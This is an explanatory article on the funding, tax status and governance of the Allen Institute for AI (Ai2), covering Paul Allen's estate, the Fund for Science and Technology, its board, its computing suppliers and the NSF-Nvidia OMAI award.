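# How the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is funded and governed

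## Yearly gifts from Paul Allen and his estate, and whether Ai2 has an endowment

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2, or AI2 in older sources) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, according to Ai2's *About us*. It is separate from the Allen Institute, which does bioscience. Its best-known work is OLMo, a family of language models that Ai2 began releasing in 2024.

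OLMo is unusual for how much of it Ai2 gives away. A trained language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Some developers publish little besides the weights. Anyone can run or adapt such an open-weight model, but outsiders cannot inspect its training text or repeat the training. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and evaluation tools. Ai2 described OLMo in those terms in its tax return for 2024, which is available on *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica's database of charity filings.

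Ai2 gives away everything it makes, so it has little to sell. In 2024 it earned $233,276 from royalties and licences and spent $145.4 million. So far, Allen or an organisation built from his fortune has nearly always covered the difference. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* lists the funders in order. Vulcan, Allen's private company for his investments and philanthropy, came first, followed by his estate, the property he left at his death in October 2018. The main funder now is the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), a $3.1 billion private foundation that the estate endowed and that launched publicly in August 2025.

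One fortune has supported Ai2 for more than a decade, but that alone does not make it an endowed institute. An endowment is invested capital that an organisation owns and whose returns pay for its work. The organisation spends a few per cent of the capital annually, leaves the rest invested, and needs nobody's approval to hire people or start a project. A donor who promises yearly gifts can supply the same income, but keeps the capital and may later change the amount, attach conditions or stop. The two arrangements are hard to tell apart in a single year's budget, but the difference matters a great deal to an institute that wants to plan several generations of models. With yearly gifts, it has to commit to staff and computing before it knows what the donor will give in later years.

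### The commitment "in perpetuity"

In 2013 Allen recruited Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington computer scientist who had founded several companies, to launch and lead the institute. After Allen died, his sister Jody Allen became executor and trustee of his estate, with instructions in his will that outsiders have not seen. In early 2022 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the estate would probably sell or spin off many of his holdings, including real estate and sports teams. Ai2 looked like an exception because people around it considered it a fundamental part of Allen's legacy.

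In March 2021, Vulcan was preparing to move its AI projects for conservation and climate science into Ai2, along with about 50 employees. Bill Hilf, then Vulcan's chief executive and the chair of Ai2's board, told GeekWire that "AI2 will still be fully supported" but declined to say how much the estate would give.

Etzioni was more specific a year later. He told GeekWire that the estate was providing more than 95% of Ai2's $100 million in funding for 2022 and had committed to support the institute in perpetuity. The details were still open. Ai2 and the estate were writing a 10-year plan that would set the exact amounts for 2023 to 2033, and Etzioni expected the estate's contribution to grow beyond $100 million over time while Ai2 also raised more money of its own. (The largest outside award since then is a five-year, $152 million project with the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia,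 which GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* covers.)

These statements deserve some caution because they all came from the head of the organisation receiving the money. When GeekWire asked Vulcan, a representative sent the reporters back to Ai2. Etzioni stepped down as chief executive at the end of September 2022, before the period covered by the plan began. Neither Ai2 nor the estate appears to have published the plan, and it is unclear whether they finished it.

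Ai2's accounts are indirect evidence of how firm the commitment was. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit must record an unconditional promise of future gifts as an asset as soon as the donor makes it. It records a conditional promise only once it has met the conditions, and it never records a statement of intent. If the estate had made an unconditional ten-year pledge at the 2022 level, Ai2 would have had several hundred million dollars of pledges among its assets. In its full 2024 return, available through ProPublica, Ai2 reported pledges worth $0.9 million at the start of the year and $4.3 million at the end. The perpetual commitment was therefore most likely conditional, or an intention that Ai2 could not have enforced. The estate may well have been sincere, but the commitment gave Ai2 no capital and no legal claim to any.

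### Two nonprofits with one name

The amount Allen himself gave is hard to establish because two legal entities have filed tax returns under Ai2's name, and neither set of returns covers the institute's main spending before 2021.

ProPublica's *Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* lists the older entity's returns from 2010 to 2022. This entity existed before the institute did, and in 2012 it received $950,000. It stayed small, with revenue peaking at $1.85 million in 2020, and its last return, also on ProPublica, records its dissolution in December 2022. The present entity dates from 2018, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. ProPublica's figures for it begin in 2021, when it had $53.0 million in revenue.

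The older foundation cannot have been paying for Ai2. In March 2021, by GeekWire's count, 120 people worked on nonprofit research at the institute and nearly 100 more on its incubator, which helps start AI companies. The foundation's wage bill for 2021 was $1.29 million, or less than $11,000 for each of the 120 researchers. It reported 14 employees earning more than $50,000. The same return lists Etzioni as an unpaid vice president working one hour a week for the foundation, so his salary as chief executive of the institute came from somewhere else.

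The foundation's donor lists give a clue to where. In its return for 2020, on ProPublica, it listed two contributors, Allen's estate and Vulcan. In its return for 2021, also on ProPublica, it listed the estate and an "Allen Institute for AI S-Corp" at Vulcan's street address. An S corporation is a US business whose owners, rather than the company, pay the income tax on its profits. The foundation also reported on the tax form that it had exchanged goods, services or facilities with a "disqualified person", the legal term for an insider such as a major donor or a company that the donor controls.

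So a for-profit company with Ai2's name existed alongside the nonprofit and gave it money. The most likely explanation is that this company, or Vulcan directly, employed most of the staff and paid most of the bills until the present nonprofit took over during 2021. Hilf's description of the Vulcan teams moving into "that new entity" in 2021 fits this explanation. This is still an inference, because the returns list the company as a donor but never as an employer.

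If this is right, it explains the gap in the record. US charities must make their tax returns public and private companies need not, so Allen could fund a research institute through a company for years without disclosing the cost. It also affects how to read the present entity's figures for its first two years. Its spending on ordinary salaries rose from $22.8 million in 2021 to $47.3 million in 2022. Ai2 took on Vulcan's 50 people and hired others, but GeekWire still described it as a 200-person institute in early 2022, and growth on that scale would not double the payroll. Most of the increase probably came from employees who moved onto the nonprofit's payroll partway through 2021.

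### What the accounts contain

The present entity's returns, as ProPublica summarises them, give these totals:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Contributions as share of revenue | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $53.0m | $43.6m | 100.0% | $10.2m |
| 2022 | $103.2m | $97.3m | 99.8% | $15.9m |
| 2023 | $110.9m | $110.9m | 99.6% | $18.1m |
| 2024 | $205.8m | $145.4m | 99.0% | $81.5m |

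The contributions column includes gifts and grants of every kind and does not separate the estate from other donors. The 2022 total matches the budget of about $100 million that Etzioni cited, which makes his account of the budget credible, although the returns cannot confirm the 95%.

For three years Ai2 spent about what it received. In 2023 its revenue exceeded its expenses by $12,637, about an hour's spending. An institute building an endowment would have run large surpluses and invested them.

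In 2024, Ai2's revenue nearly doubled, and it finished the year with a surplus of $60.4 million. The balance sheet in the same return suggests that the estate had not begun to endow the institute.

Ai2 ended 2024 with $31.1 million, made up of $6.3 million in cash and $24.8 million in savings and short-term deposits. It was spending $12.1 million a month, so the money would have lasted about 2.6 months. It also owed $57.4 million. Its other investments, totaling $3.8 million, were stakes in a handful of affiliated companies, mostly connected with the incubator. Etzioni had hoped in 2022 that the incubator might one day bring in significant revenue, though he did not count on it in the 10-year plan. For tax purposes, Ai2 reported capital gains of about $10 million in 2024, almost all from those affiliates, which was less than it spent in a month.

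Ai2's investment income also suggests that it has no sizable endowment. In 2024 it received no dividends and $668,959 in interest, enough to run the institute for less than two days. It also reported all its net assets as free of donor restrictions. A permanent endowment from a donor has to be reported as restricted, because the recipient may not spend the principal. A board can set aside unrestricted money and treat it as an endowment, but Ai2 had $31.1 million in the bank, which left its board very little to set aside.

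Most of the surplus had in effect already gone on property and equipment, which rose in value from $3.5 million to $63.5 million over the year, an increase of $60.1 million that nearly equals the surplus. By accounting convention, a gift counts as revenue when it arrives, but the cost of a long-lasting purchase is recorded gradually, as depreciation, over the years it is used. An institute that receives $60 million and immediately spends it on equipment therefore reports a $60 million surplus. Ai2's debts and savings also grew in 2024, so the near-match does not show which money paid for the equipment, but it does mean that the $205.8 million is a poor guide to the level of yearly support.

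Ai2 did not say in the return what it had bought, and the line covers land, buildings and equipment together, but the depreciation narrows it down a little. Ai2 charged $6.5 million of depreciation in 2024. Adding that back implies purchases of around $66.6 million, if it sold nothing. Land does not depreciate, and an office building at that price would lose only about $1.7 million a year on the usual 39-year schedule. Even if Ai2 had also written off everything it owned at the start of the year, the total would have been about $5.2 million, so at least part of the money must have gone on things with a shorter life. Servers bought around the middle of the year and written off over five years would produce about $6.7 million, close to the actual charge. Computing hardware is therefore a good guess for an institute that trains language models, although fitting out rented offices could account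 for some of the sum.

Hardware of that kind reduces how much computing Ai2 has to rent for its next models. But it can't be used to pay salaries, and it loses its value within a few years, whereas an endowment's capital is meant to last.

It is hard to tell whether Ai2's financial position improved in 2025, because its full return for that year does not appear to be public. *Audit 407615* (2026), ProcurementExpress' record of an audit that covers only federal awards, shows that Ai2 spent $2.33 million of federal money that year, but it gives no total for revenue or savings.

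Ai2's own assets are far too small to support it. US tax rules use 5% of a private foundation's investment assets as the benchmark for what it should pay out each year. At that rate, Ai2 would need about $2.9 billion to cover its 2024 budget. All of its net assets, including equipment, would yield $4.1 million a year, enough to run Ai2 for ten days. Allen's estate put $3.1 billion into FFST, which is close to the amount Ai2 would need, but FFST owns that money, and Ai2 receives a share of the returns only when FFST decides to give one.

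## Nonprofit status, the board and who controls Ai2

FFST can refuse Ai2 money, but neither it nor anyone else owns Ai2. Ai2's *Privacy Notice* (2026) gives its legal status as a 501(c)(3) organisation, after the section of the US tax code that covers charities. A 501(c)(3) has no shareholders. It may pay staff and suppliers reasonable amounts, but it may not distribute profits to founders, donors or directors, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to a public purpose. Allen's estate therefore cannot sell Ai2 and keep the proceeds for its beneficiaries, as it can with a sports team. Ai2's board of directors has legal authority over the institute.

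### Public charity or private foundation

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. A public charity usually gets its money from government or many donors. A private foundation has one or a few donors, so there are fewer outsiders to notice if insiders misuse it, and it must follow stricter rules. Most private foundations give grants to others, but a private operating foundation spends its money mainly on its own work, as a museum or research institute might.

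ProPublica has Ai2's public-charity returns (Form 990) for 2021 and 2022 and its private-foundation returns (Form 990-PF) for 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 return, which the website Siviq reproduces line by line, Ai2 ticked the box for operating foundations.

Charity databases differ on its status since then. The directory GetHoldings calls Ai2 a public charity and dates its current ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to August 2025. If that were right, the foundation rules would have stopped applying to Ai2 after two years. But GiveRadar, which draws on IRS records and last updated its entry in May 2026, lists Ai2 as a "private operating foundation (other)".

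An older copy of the IRS data helps to reconcile them. In December 2024 Charity Navigator, which rates charities, still showed a ruling from 2020 and the code for a publicly supported charity. The classification therefore changed at some point between December 2024 and May 2026, and the August 2025 ruling falls in that period. Most likely the ruling is what moved Ai2 into the foundation category, and GetHoldings applies "public charity" to 501(c)(3) organisations as a default. Ai2 is almost certainly a private operating foundation today. (The word "other" separates it from a small class of operating foundations that pay no tax on their investment income.)

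### The public-support test

For a charity like Ai2, the classification depends mostly on how much of its support over five years counts as public, which normally has to be at least a third. Government grants count in full, but gifts from a person, company or private foundation count only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Related donors, such as an estate and a company it owns, share a single 2% limit.

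In an invented example, an institute receives $500 million of support over five years, $475 million from one donor and $25 million from government. The donor's money counts as public support only up to 2% of the total, or $10 million. With the government money, public support comes to $35 million, or 7%. The IRS can make an exception for a charity that reaches 10% and actively seeks wider support, but this institute falls short of that too. A bigger gift from the same donor would lower the percentage. To pass without the exception, the institute would need about $192 million more from government.

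If one donor provides a share *s* of a charity's total support, public support cannot exceed (1 − *s*) + 2%. The charity therefore fails the one-third test if *s* is more than about 69%.

If the estate's share was more than 95%, as Etzioni said, public support for 2022 would be below 7%. The 2022 return is consistent with a low figure. On it, Ai2 reported $2.1 million in government grants and $100.9 million in other gifts, according to Intellispect, another database of filings.

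The timing is also consistent with Ai2 failing the public support test. The IRS treats a new charity as publicly supported for its first five years if it can reasonably expect to pass the test, and checks the actual figures starting in the sixth year. Cause IQ's *Ai2* dates the present legal entity to 2018, so its sixth year was 2023, the first year for which it filed as a foundation. Ai2 does not appear to have explained the change, so this is an inference, but failing the test is by far the most likely reason. The switch from the estate to FFST would not help Ai2 pass, because the 2% limit also applies to grants from private foundations.

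### What foundation status requires

Ai2 easily meets the spending requirement for operating foundations. The minimum they must spend on their own charitable work is 85% of the smaller of two figures: adjusted net income, which excludes gifts and long-term capital gains, and 5% of investment assets. In 2024 those figures were $1.45 million and $2.31 million for Ai2, so it had to spend at least $1.23 million. It spent $127.0 million on its own work, roughly 100 times as much.

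It also has to pass one of three other tests. The easiest for Ai2 is the endowment test, which requires it to spend two thirds of the $2.31 million, or $1.54 million. Congress wrote these tests for foundations that keep their capital instead of spending it, and Ai2 has very little capital.

Foundations also pay a 1.39% tax on net investment income. The rate is printed on the form in Ai2's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (2023), the last return of the older foundation with the same name. Ai2's investment income for 2024 was $11.8 million, mostly gains from its incubator affiliates, and the tax came to $163,998. A public charity would have paid nothing, but the tax was only about 0.1% of Ai2's spending.

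The self-dealing rules are more restrictive. They cover all "disqualified persons", including directors, senior managers, close relatives, and major donors and their companies. A foundation may not buy from, sell to, rent from or lend to them, even at a fair price. It may pay them reasonable salaries for professional work and accept free goods and services from them.

A public charity has more freedom because it can do business with an insider at a fair price if it discloses the deal. ProPublica notes that Ai2 reported conflict-of-interest transactions for 2022, the last year it filed the public-charity form. This disclosure is not evidence of wrongdoing. Since 2023, Ai2 has had to consider whether such a deal is legal at all, as well as whether the price is fair.

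When a private foundation gives money to an organisation that is not a public charity, it generally has to check the recipient beforehand, set written terms and collect reports on the spending. Ai2's main funder, FFST, is a private foundation, so it would normally have to do this for Ai2, though the rule doesn't require it to choose Ai2's projects. Ai2 does the same for its own subsidiary in Israel, to which it gave $2.73 million in 2024 for research and cloud computing.

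Since 2023, foundation status has also meant that Ai2 must disclose more about its donors but less about its board. A public charity may remove donors' names from the public copy of its return, but a foundation must name everyone who gave $5,000 or more. The older foundation therefore named Allen's estate and Vulcan in Ai2's *Form 990-PF* for 2020. The same rule covers the present institute's returns for 2023 and 2024, so their donor schedules are better evidence of the estate's share than Etzioni's estimate. The foundation form lacks the public-charity form's governance section, where a charity reports how many of its directors are independent and whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

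### The board

A nonprofit's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets their pay, approves the budget and decides strategy. When Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026, the board named Peter Clark interim chief executive and began a search for a successor, GeekWire reported. The directors do not run the institute from day to day. Ai2's 2024 tax return reported that each of the seven directors worked one hour a week without pay, while Farhadi received $2.1 million.

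The table gives those seven directors, with the positions that Ai2's *Board of Directors* listed in May 2024.

| Director | Position in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Bill Hilf (chair) | Chief executive, Vale Group (formerly Vulcan) |
| Jody Allen | Trustee, Paul G. Allen Trust; co-founder and chair, Allen Institute |
| Steve Hall | Venture partner, Cercano Management |
| Ana Mari Cauce | President, University of Washington |
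| Ed Lazowska | Computer science professor, University of Washington |
| Hope Cochran | Managing director, Madrona Venture Group |
| Peter Lee | Corporate vice president, Microsoft Research & Incubations |

Besides Jody Allen, two of them had ties to Paul Allen's fortune. Hilf had run Vulcan and had been a manager of the Paul G. Allen Family Foundation in 2016, according to Siviq's *Bill Hilf*. Hall's firm, Cercano, grew out of Vulcan's investment arm.

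The number of Allen-linked directors on the seven-seat board rose from two to three in 2024. Jody Allen first appears in that year's return, which no longer lists Etzioni, a director through 2023. Hilf, Hall and the four directors without an Allen post had all served since at least 2021.

The membership has probably changed again since then. In February 2026 Ai2's page listed Farhadi as a director, along with a managing director of Madrona and a venture partner at Cercano. By late November Ai2 had removed all three from the page and added chair of FFST to Jody Allen's titles. The other two, Cochran and Hall, may have left the board or changed jobs, but neither departure is confirmed. Hilf was still chair in March 2026.

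### How independent Ai2 is

Ai2 called itself "an independent, scientific research institute" in its 2024 tax return. Charity Navigator also lists it as "independent", but that is an IRS code for a charity that does not belong to a larger national or regional group, and it has nothing to do with donors. Whether Ai2's own description is fair depends on whether "independent" means that it doesn't take orders from others or that it doesn't rely on their money.

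The description is fairly accurate in the legal sense, since three directors out of seven cannot carry a vote by themselves. By contrast, the older foundation's returns after Paul Allen's death, available on ProPublica, list Jody Allen as the only director. A minority can still lead a board, especially when it includes the chair and a trustee of the main donor's fortune. Any right of the estate or the trust to appoint or remove directors would also matter a great deal. Ai2's bylaws would show whether either has that right, but Ai2 does not appear to publish them.

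It is harder to judge how much protection the other four directors gave, because some of them had interests of their own. Cauce and Lazowska came from the University of Washington, whose computer science school is named after Allen. In 2022 Ai2 gave $3.16 million to 14 organisations, including $1.85 million to the university. Research institutes often make grants to nearby universities, and such a grant does not enrich a director who works there, but that director would normally abstain from the decision. Cochran's firm invests in young technology companies, the kind that come out of Ai2's incubator.

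Lee's seat looks more awkward than it did in 2024, because Microsoft has since hired Farhadi and other senior Ai2 researchers, a move reported by The Decoder. A Microsoft executive on Ai2's board could learn about its plans and staff. There is no report that Lee was involved in the hiring, and the recruits joined Microsoft AI, whereas Lee's post was in Microsoft's research division. Ai2's purchases do not suggest favouritism either, since Microsoft was not among its five highest-paid contractors in 2024. Three of those contractors, including Amazon, sold Ai2 cloud computing.

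The self-dealing rules would not cover most of these overlaps. Microsoft does not become a disqualified person because one of its employees is an Ai2 director, and the rules exempt dealings between 501(c)(3) organisations. That exemption also covers the most important overlap, so Jody Allen can legally chair FFST and vote at Ai2. Directors still have an ordinary duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in Ai2's interest when deciding its business. They usually handle a conflict by declaring it and abstaining. That can work well for a grant to a university or a contract with a supplier, but it does much less about FFST, because Ai2 would need FFST's money just as much if Jody Allen abstained.

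Ai2 is therefore not financially independent, and it is more exposed than its bioscience namesake, the Allen Institute. The Allen Institute's *Financial Statements and Single Audit Reports* class Allen's estate and trust as a related party, which roughly means someone with significant influence over an organisation. The estate and trust provided 65% of that institute's support in 2023, but federal grants and contracts supplied another 27%. Government grants made up 2% of Ai2's revenue in 2022.

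Ai2's directors could reject FFST's terms, but the institute has no endowment to draw on instead. FFST is now moving Ai2 to proposal-based funding, in which the funder judges applications for particular projects, according to Particle News' summary of GeekWire's reporting, *Microsoft hires Ai2's Ali Farhadi and UW researchers for Suleyman's Superintelligence team*. FFST did not need a vote of Ai2's board to make this change.

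## Outside grants and computing power

Ai2 could afford to turn down FFST's terms only if it had enough money from elsewhere. It has substantial outside support, mainly from the $152 million project that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker Nvidia announced in August 2025. But most of this support comes as restricted grants, which Ai2 may spend only on the purpose the donor has set, or as gifts in kind, which are goods or services such as servers, software licences or cloud credits.

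Grant announcements often combine cash, equipment and cloud credits into one total, which is a poor guide to what an institute can spend. The total usually covers several years, and donated hardware costs money to house, power and maintain. The value of donated computing to Ai2 also depends on what it would otherwise have bought. Cloud credits, for example, are worth their face value only if Ai2 would have bought the same service from the same company at full price.

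### What Ai2 pays for computing

Four of Ai2's five highest-paid contractors in 2024 supplied computing, according to the tax return on Siviq.

| Supplier | Paid in 2024 | Service listed in the return |
|---|---|---|
| SADA Systems | $9.5m | Cloud computing |
| Cirrascale Cloud Services | $7.4m | Managed service |
| Amazon Web Services | $6.8m | Cloud computing |
| MosaicML | $6.3m | Cloud computing |

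These payments total $29.9 million, about a fifth of Ai2's spending that year. The largest was probably for Google's cloud services, which SADA resells. The full cost of computing was higher, because the total leaves out smaller suppliers and any hardware that Ai2 owns.

Ai2 probably owns a lot of computing hardware. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on an Ai2 robotics model, describes Jupiter, an Ai2 cluster in Austin, Texas, that Cirrascale operates. Jupiter has 1,024 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most large AI models. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting a cluster that size for a year would cost $17.9 million, more than twice what Cirrascale received. Ai2 may have rented Jupiter for only part of 2024, but it more likely bought the machines and paid Cirrascale to run them. That would fit the "managed service" label and help explain the $60.1 million rise in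 Ai2's property and equipment that year.

The $2 price comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to estimate the cost of the team's largest model. Training and evaluating Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million. That is small relative to the institute's nine-figure budget, but it covers little more than applying a finished training recipe. The estimate leaves out staff and the research on smaller models that produced the recipe. It also excludes a further 21 days on 224 GPUs for the improved Olmo 3.1 Think, which would add about $0.2 million at the same price.

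Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If that held for Olmo 3, computing for the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. A donor who paid only for the final run would leave Ai2 to cover most of that cost.

### Computing from partners

Ai2 has never relied entirely on computing it paid for. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) credited a partnership with AMD, a chipmaker, and CSC, a Finnish computing centre, for access to the LUMI supercomputer for the first OLMo. They also used MosaicML's machines and thanked its team for sharing technical experience. Ai2 paid MosaicML $6.3 million in 2024, so it is hard to say whether MosaicML was a partner or a supplier.

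By the second generation of OLMo, Ai2 had larger clusters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists Jupiter and Augusta, which runs on Google's cloud. Outside help with OLMo 2 included credits for inference (running a trained model) from Microsoft Azure and from a US government pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI computing.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used computing power from the cloud company Lambda and Oak Ridge National Laboratory for a more experimental model, described in *Olmo Hybrid*. Three of the authors worked for Lambda. The model has a recurrent design in place of three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B. It matched Olmo 3 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens (pieces of text).

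Donated computing suits an experiment like this, which has a definite end and gives the supplier a result it can point to. AMD, for example, competes with Nvidia, so it benefits when a model trained on AMD chips is published. Planning several generations of models around donations is much harder, because a supplier may not repeat its offer.

### OMAI

The $152 million Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project is meant to give Ai2 that kind of continuity. ("Multimodal" models handle images and other data as well as text.) Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Noah Smith, a senior Ai2 researcher and University of Washington professor, leads the project. The co-leaders came from the University of Washington, the University of Hawai'i at Hilo, the University of New Hampshire and the University of New Mexico. One of them, who also worked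 at Ai2, has since left the institute.

NSF argued in its announcement that powerful models now cost more to build than university labs can afford. It is funding the project through a programme for research infrastructure that is too big for an ordinary grant and too small to be a national facility, in effect treating a family of language models as shared scientific equipment. Planned early uses include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do.

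Some of the money goes to the partners. The University of New Hampshire reported a sub-award of more than $500,000, which pays Samuel Carton to help manage a community of scientists who try the models and to use their feedback in designing the interfaces. It also funds his own research on materials.

The award abstract, reproduced in the government awards database HigherGov, commits the project to open models, data and evaluations, and to open-source interfaces. Ai2 is to keep the models up to date with recent scientific publications, and the long-term plan is to offer them to researchers at little or no cost. The abstract is not a contract, and the detailed terms do not appear to be public. But a fully open release is much of what NSF is paying for, so Ai2 would find it hard to deliver only the model weights.

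At least part of Nvidia's share is in kind. GeekWire reports that the company is supplying HGX B300 systems and AI Enterprise software. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, a secondary summary, describes the whole $77 million as "technology, resources, and expertise", while Ai2 has called it an investment. None of the three gives a cash amount. The contribution may cost Nvidia well under $77 million, because the company can supply its own products for less than customers pay, and an extra software licence costs it almost nothing.

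The new cluster came online outside Austin in May 2026. Cirrascale manages both it and Jupiter. Ai2 does not appear to have published how many chips the new cluster has. It said in its announcement that it had put efficient use and sharing ahead of "raw scale".

Ai2 already credits OMAI with several models, but they are weak evidence of what the cluster can do. Molmo 2, MolmoPoint and Olmo Hybrid all came out before the cluster was running. The project's website, *NSF OMAI*, also lists Olmo 3, which Ai2 released three months into the award, and a training method called BAR, dated July 2025, a month before the award began. Unless that date is wrong, the list includes work Ai2 finished without OMAI money. The project's first major planned model was due about 18 months into the award, around February 2027.

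### How much of the $152 million is committed

Governments often announce the full value of an award but commit the money in instalments. NSF's *Research Infrastructure*, the award record, gives an estimated total of $75 million. As of June 2026, NSF had obligated (legally committed) $18.1 million, which is 24% of NSF's share and 12% of the headline figure. The obligated amount had not changed since November 2025. A second record, NSF's *Governing Cooperative Agreement*, adds only $1.

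NSF's $75 million averages $15 million a year, so the first instalment was slightly more than a year's share and is not a sign of trouble. As of June, NSF still had $56.9 million to commit. The federal record lists the non-federal amount as zero, so it doesn't include Nvidia's contribution or show how much of it has arrived.

Ai2 also spent the money slowly at first. Its federal audit shows $2.33 million of federal spending in 2025, so it spent at most that much of the OMAI award in the award's first four and a half months.

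The $152 million averages $30.4 million a year over five years, which is 21% of what Ai2 spent in 2024 and, by coincidence, almost exactly what it paid its four main computing suppliers. OMAI would not simply replace that computing spending, because the new cluster is for scientific models that Ai2 might not otherwise have built, and Ai2 still needs computing for robotics and its other work. The award frees up general support for other uses only where it pays for something Ai2 would have bought anyway.

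Staff costs are a bigger obstacle. Ai2 spent $75.3 million on pay and benefits in 2024, more than half its total spending. It can use some of NSF's money to pay people who work on OMAI, but it told GeekWire that the funding would mainly go on computing power. Even if NSF's entire $15 million a year went on staff, it would cover only about a fifth of that amount, and the employees it paid for would have to work on OMAI.

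### Smaller sources

In November 2026, Google agreed to give Ai2 about $5 million over three years, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, GeekWire). The cash comes to roughly $1.7 million a year, just over 1% of Ai2's 2024 spending. The grant will expand Ai2's climate team and does not support OLMo. The team plans to extend NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with AI, by adding the ocean and projecting the climate decades ahead. Ai2 plans to release the models with instructions for training and adapting them.

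The Gates Foundation gave even less. According to its grant record, it awarded Ai2 $750,952 in October 2023, enough to run Ai2 for about two days in 2024. The 26-month grant was for increasing "public understanding of AI" and of how AI might serve the groups the foundation tries to help.

Ai2 is one of the organisations supporting the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres that train AI models on patient data. The alliance is sometimes mentioned alongside these funders, but it is not a clear source of income for Ai2, which probably spends money and staff time on the partnership.

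By contrast, Ai2 can spend the proceeds from its startup incubator on anything, including salaries, but this income is irregular. Of the roughly $10 million in taxable gains that Ai2 reported for 2024, $9.2 million came from one affiliate, AI2 Holdings. Over the same year, the value of Ai2's stakes in its affiliates and other such investments fell from $17.3 million to $3.8 million, so it had much less left to sell. One very successful startup could change that, since young companies are hard to value, but Ai2 can't budget for it. The tax return also classes the stakes Ai2 sold as donated, so this income also originated in gifts.

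### Protection or new dependence

OMAI is the strongest case for outside money. NSF and Nvidia made their commitments independently of FFST, and the agreement runs until July 2030. A cluster that is already running is harder to withdraw than next year's gift. The award gives Ai2 a reason to keep its models fully open that doesn't depend on the views of its main donor or next chief executive. NSF's money also helps Ai2 meet the public-support test.

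Restricted money does little harm if it pays for work the institute already wanted to do, and Ai2 seems to be looking for such funding. *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation*, a job advert for Ai2's "reinvigorated partnerships function", includes among its tests for a partnership whether it "unlocks funding for a roadmap we already want to pursue". The new manager would also recommend which offers to decline. But a partnership can pass instead by putting Ai2's work to practical use or proving its technology in the field, so these tests would not exclude every project that pulls Ai2 away from its own plans.

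The opposing argument is that Ai2 still has its old dependency and has added new ones. NSF's later instalments depend on federal budgets. NSF also presented OMAI as part of the current White House's AI Action Plan, and the agreement runs for 18 months after the president's term ends in January 2029. If NSF stopped paying, Ai2 could be left with a cluster and not enough money to run it.

The corporate donors have interests of their own. Nvidia benefits when scientists build on models designed for its chips, and it releases open-weight models that compete with Ai2's. Google is paying Ai2 to improve a Google model, with credits that can be spent only on Google's cloud. There is no sign that either company has influenced Ai2's findings. Part of the climate project works against Google's narrow interest, because Ai2 plans to make NeuralGCM run better on widely used GPUs, so that it depends less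 on Google's own chips. The more realistic risk is that Ai2 drifts towards projects its suppliers like, because those come with free computing.

On balance, these awards make Ai2 more financially secure, as long as they add to its general support. They are a poor substitute for it, partly because Ai2 needed general support to win them. NSF chose Ai2 after it had built OLMo and Molmo, and Google.org cited Ai2's existing expertise in climate science. With only project grants, Ai2 would have much less money for the early work that persuades future funders.

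## The change to project funding in 2026 and its effect on open models

Before FFST moved to proposal-based funding, Ai2 received general support, which covered its whole budget and which its leaders could spend as they saw fit. GeekWire reported the change in March 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation. These people also expected FFST to favour real-world uses of AI over open foundation models, which are general-purpose models, such as OLMo, that developers use to build more specialised systems.

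A spokesperson for FFST replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that FFST was still developing its strategies. That is not a denial, since FFST could fund the same mission differently. By May GeekWire was reporting both changes as fact, but neither FFST nor Ai2 appears to have confirmed them publicly.

### What FFST can afford

Allen planned FFST before he died. He chose its three fields (bioscience, the environment and "AI for good") and named its board, according to *Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's final act* (Bishop, 2025). At its launch, FFST planned to give away at least $500 million over four years.

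That averages $125 million a year for all of FFST's grantees, less than the $145.4 million Ai2 alone spent in 2024, so the plan probably doesn't include Ai2's usual support. In *Focus Areas*, FFST describes its work on AI and adds that it funds Ai2 "in addition". GeekWire counted at least $30 million in FFST grants by May 2026, nine months after the launch. Ai2's usual support over those months would have been far more, so the count most likely leaves it out. This evidence is not conclusive. When FFST launched, a spokesman for the estate did not answer Bishop's question about whether FFST would take over Ai2's funding.

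Even if Ai2's money is separate from the $500 million, it comes from the same $3.1 billion endowment. Ai2's 2024 budget alone would use nearly all of a 5% yearly payout. FFST is also the main supporter of the bioscience Allen Institute, which is starting a $400 million programme to develop gene therapies for brain diseases. FFST can pay out more than 5%, but it could not do so for long without shrinking the endowment.

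This constraint may not last. Allen directed that the proceeds from his sports teams go to philanthropy, and GeekWire expects FFST to oversee a large portion. The sale of the Portland Trail Blazers was reportedly valued at $4.25 billion, and the Seattle Seahawks may fetch more than $9 billion. If FFST received half of the total, 5% of the new money would be about $330 million a year, more than twice Ai2's 2024 budget. FFST could then easily afford Ai2's general support and would withhold it only by choice.

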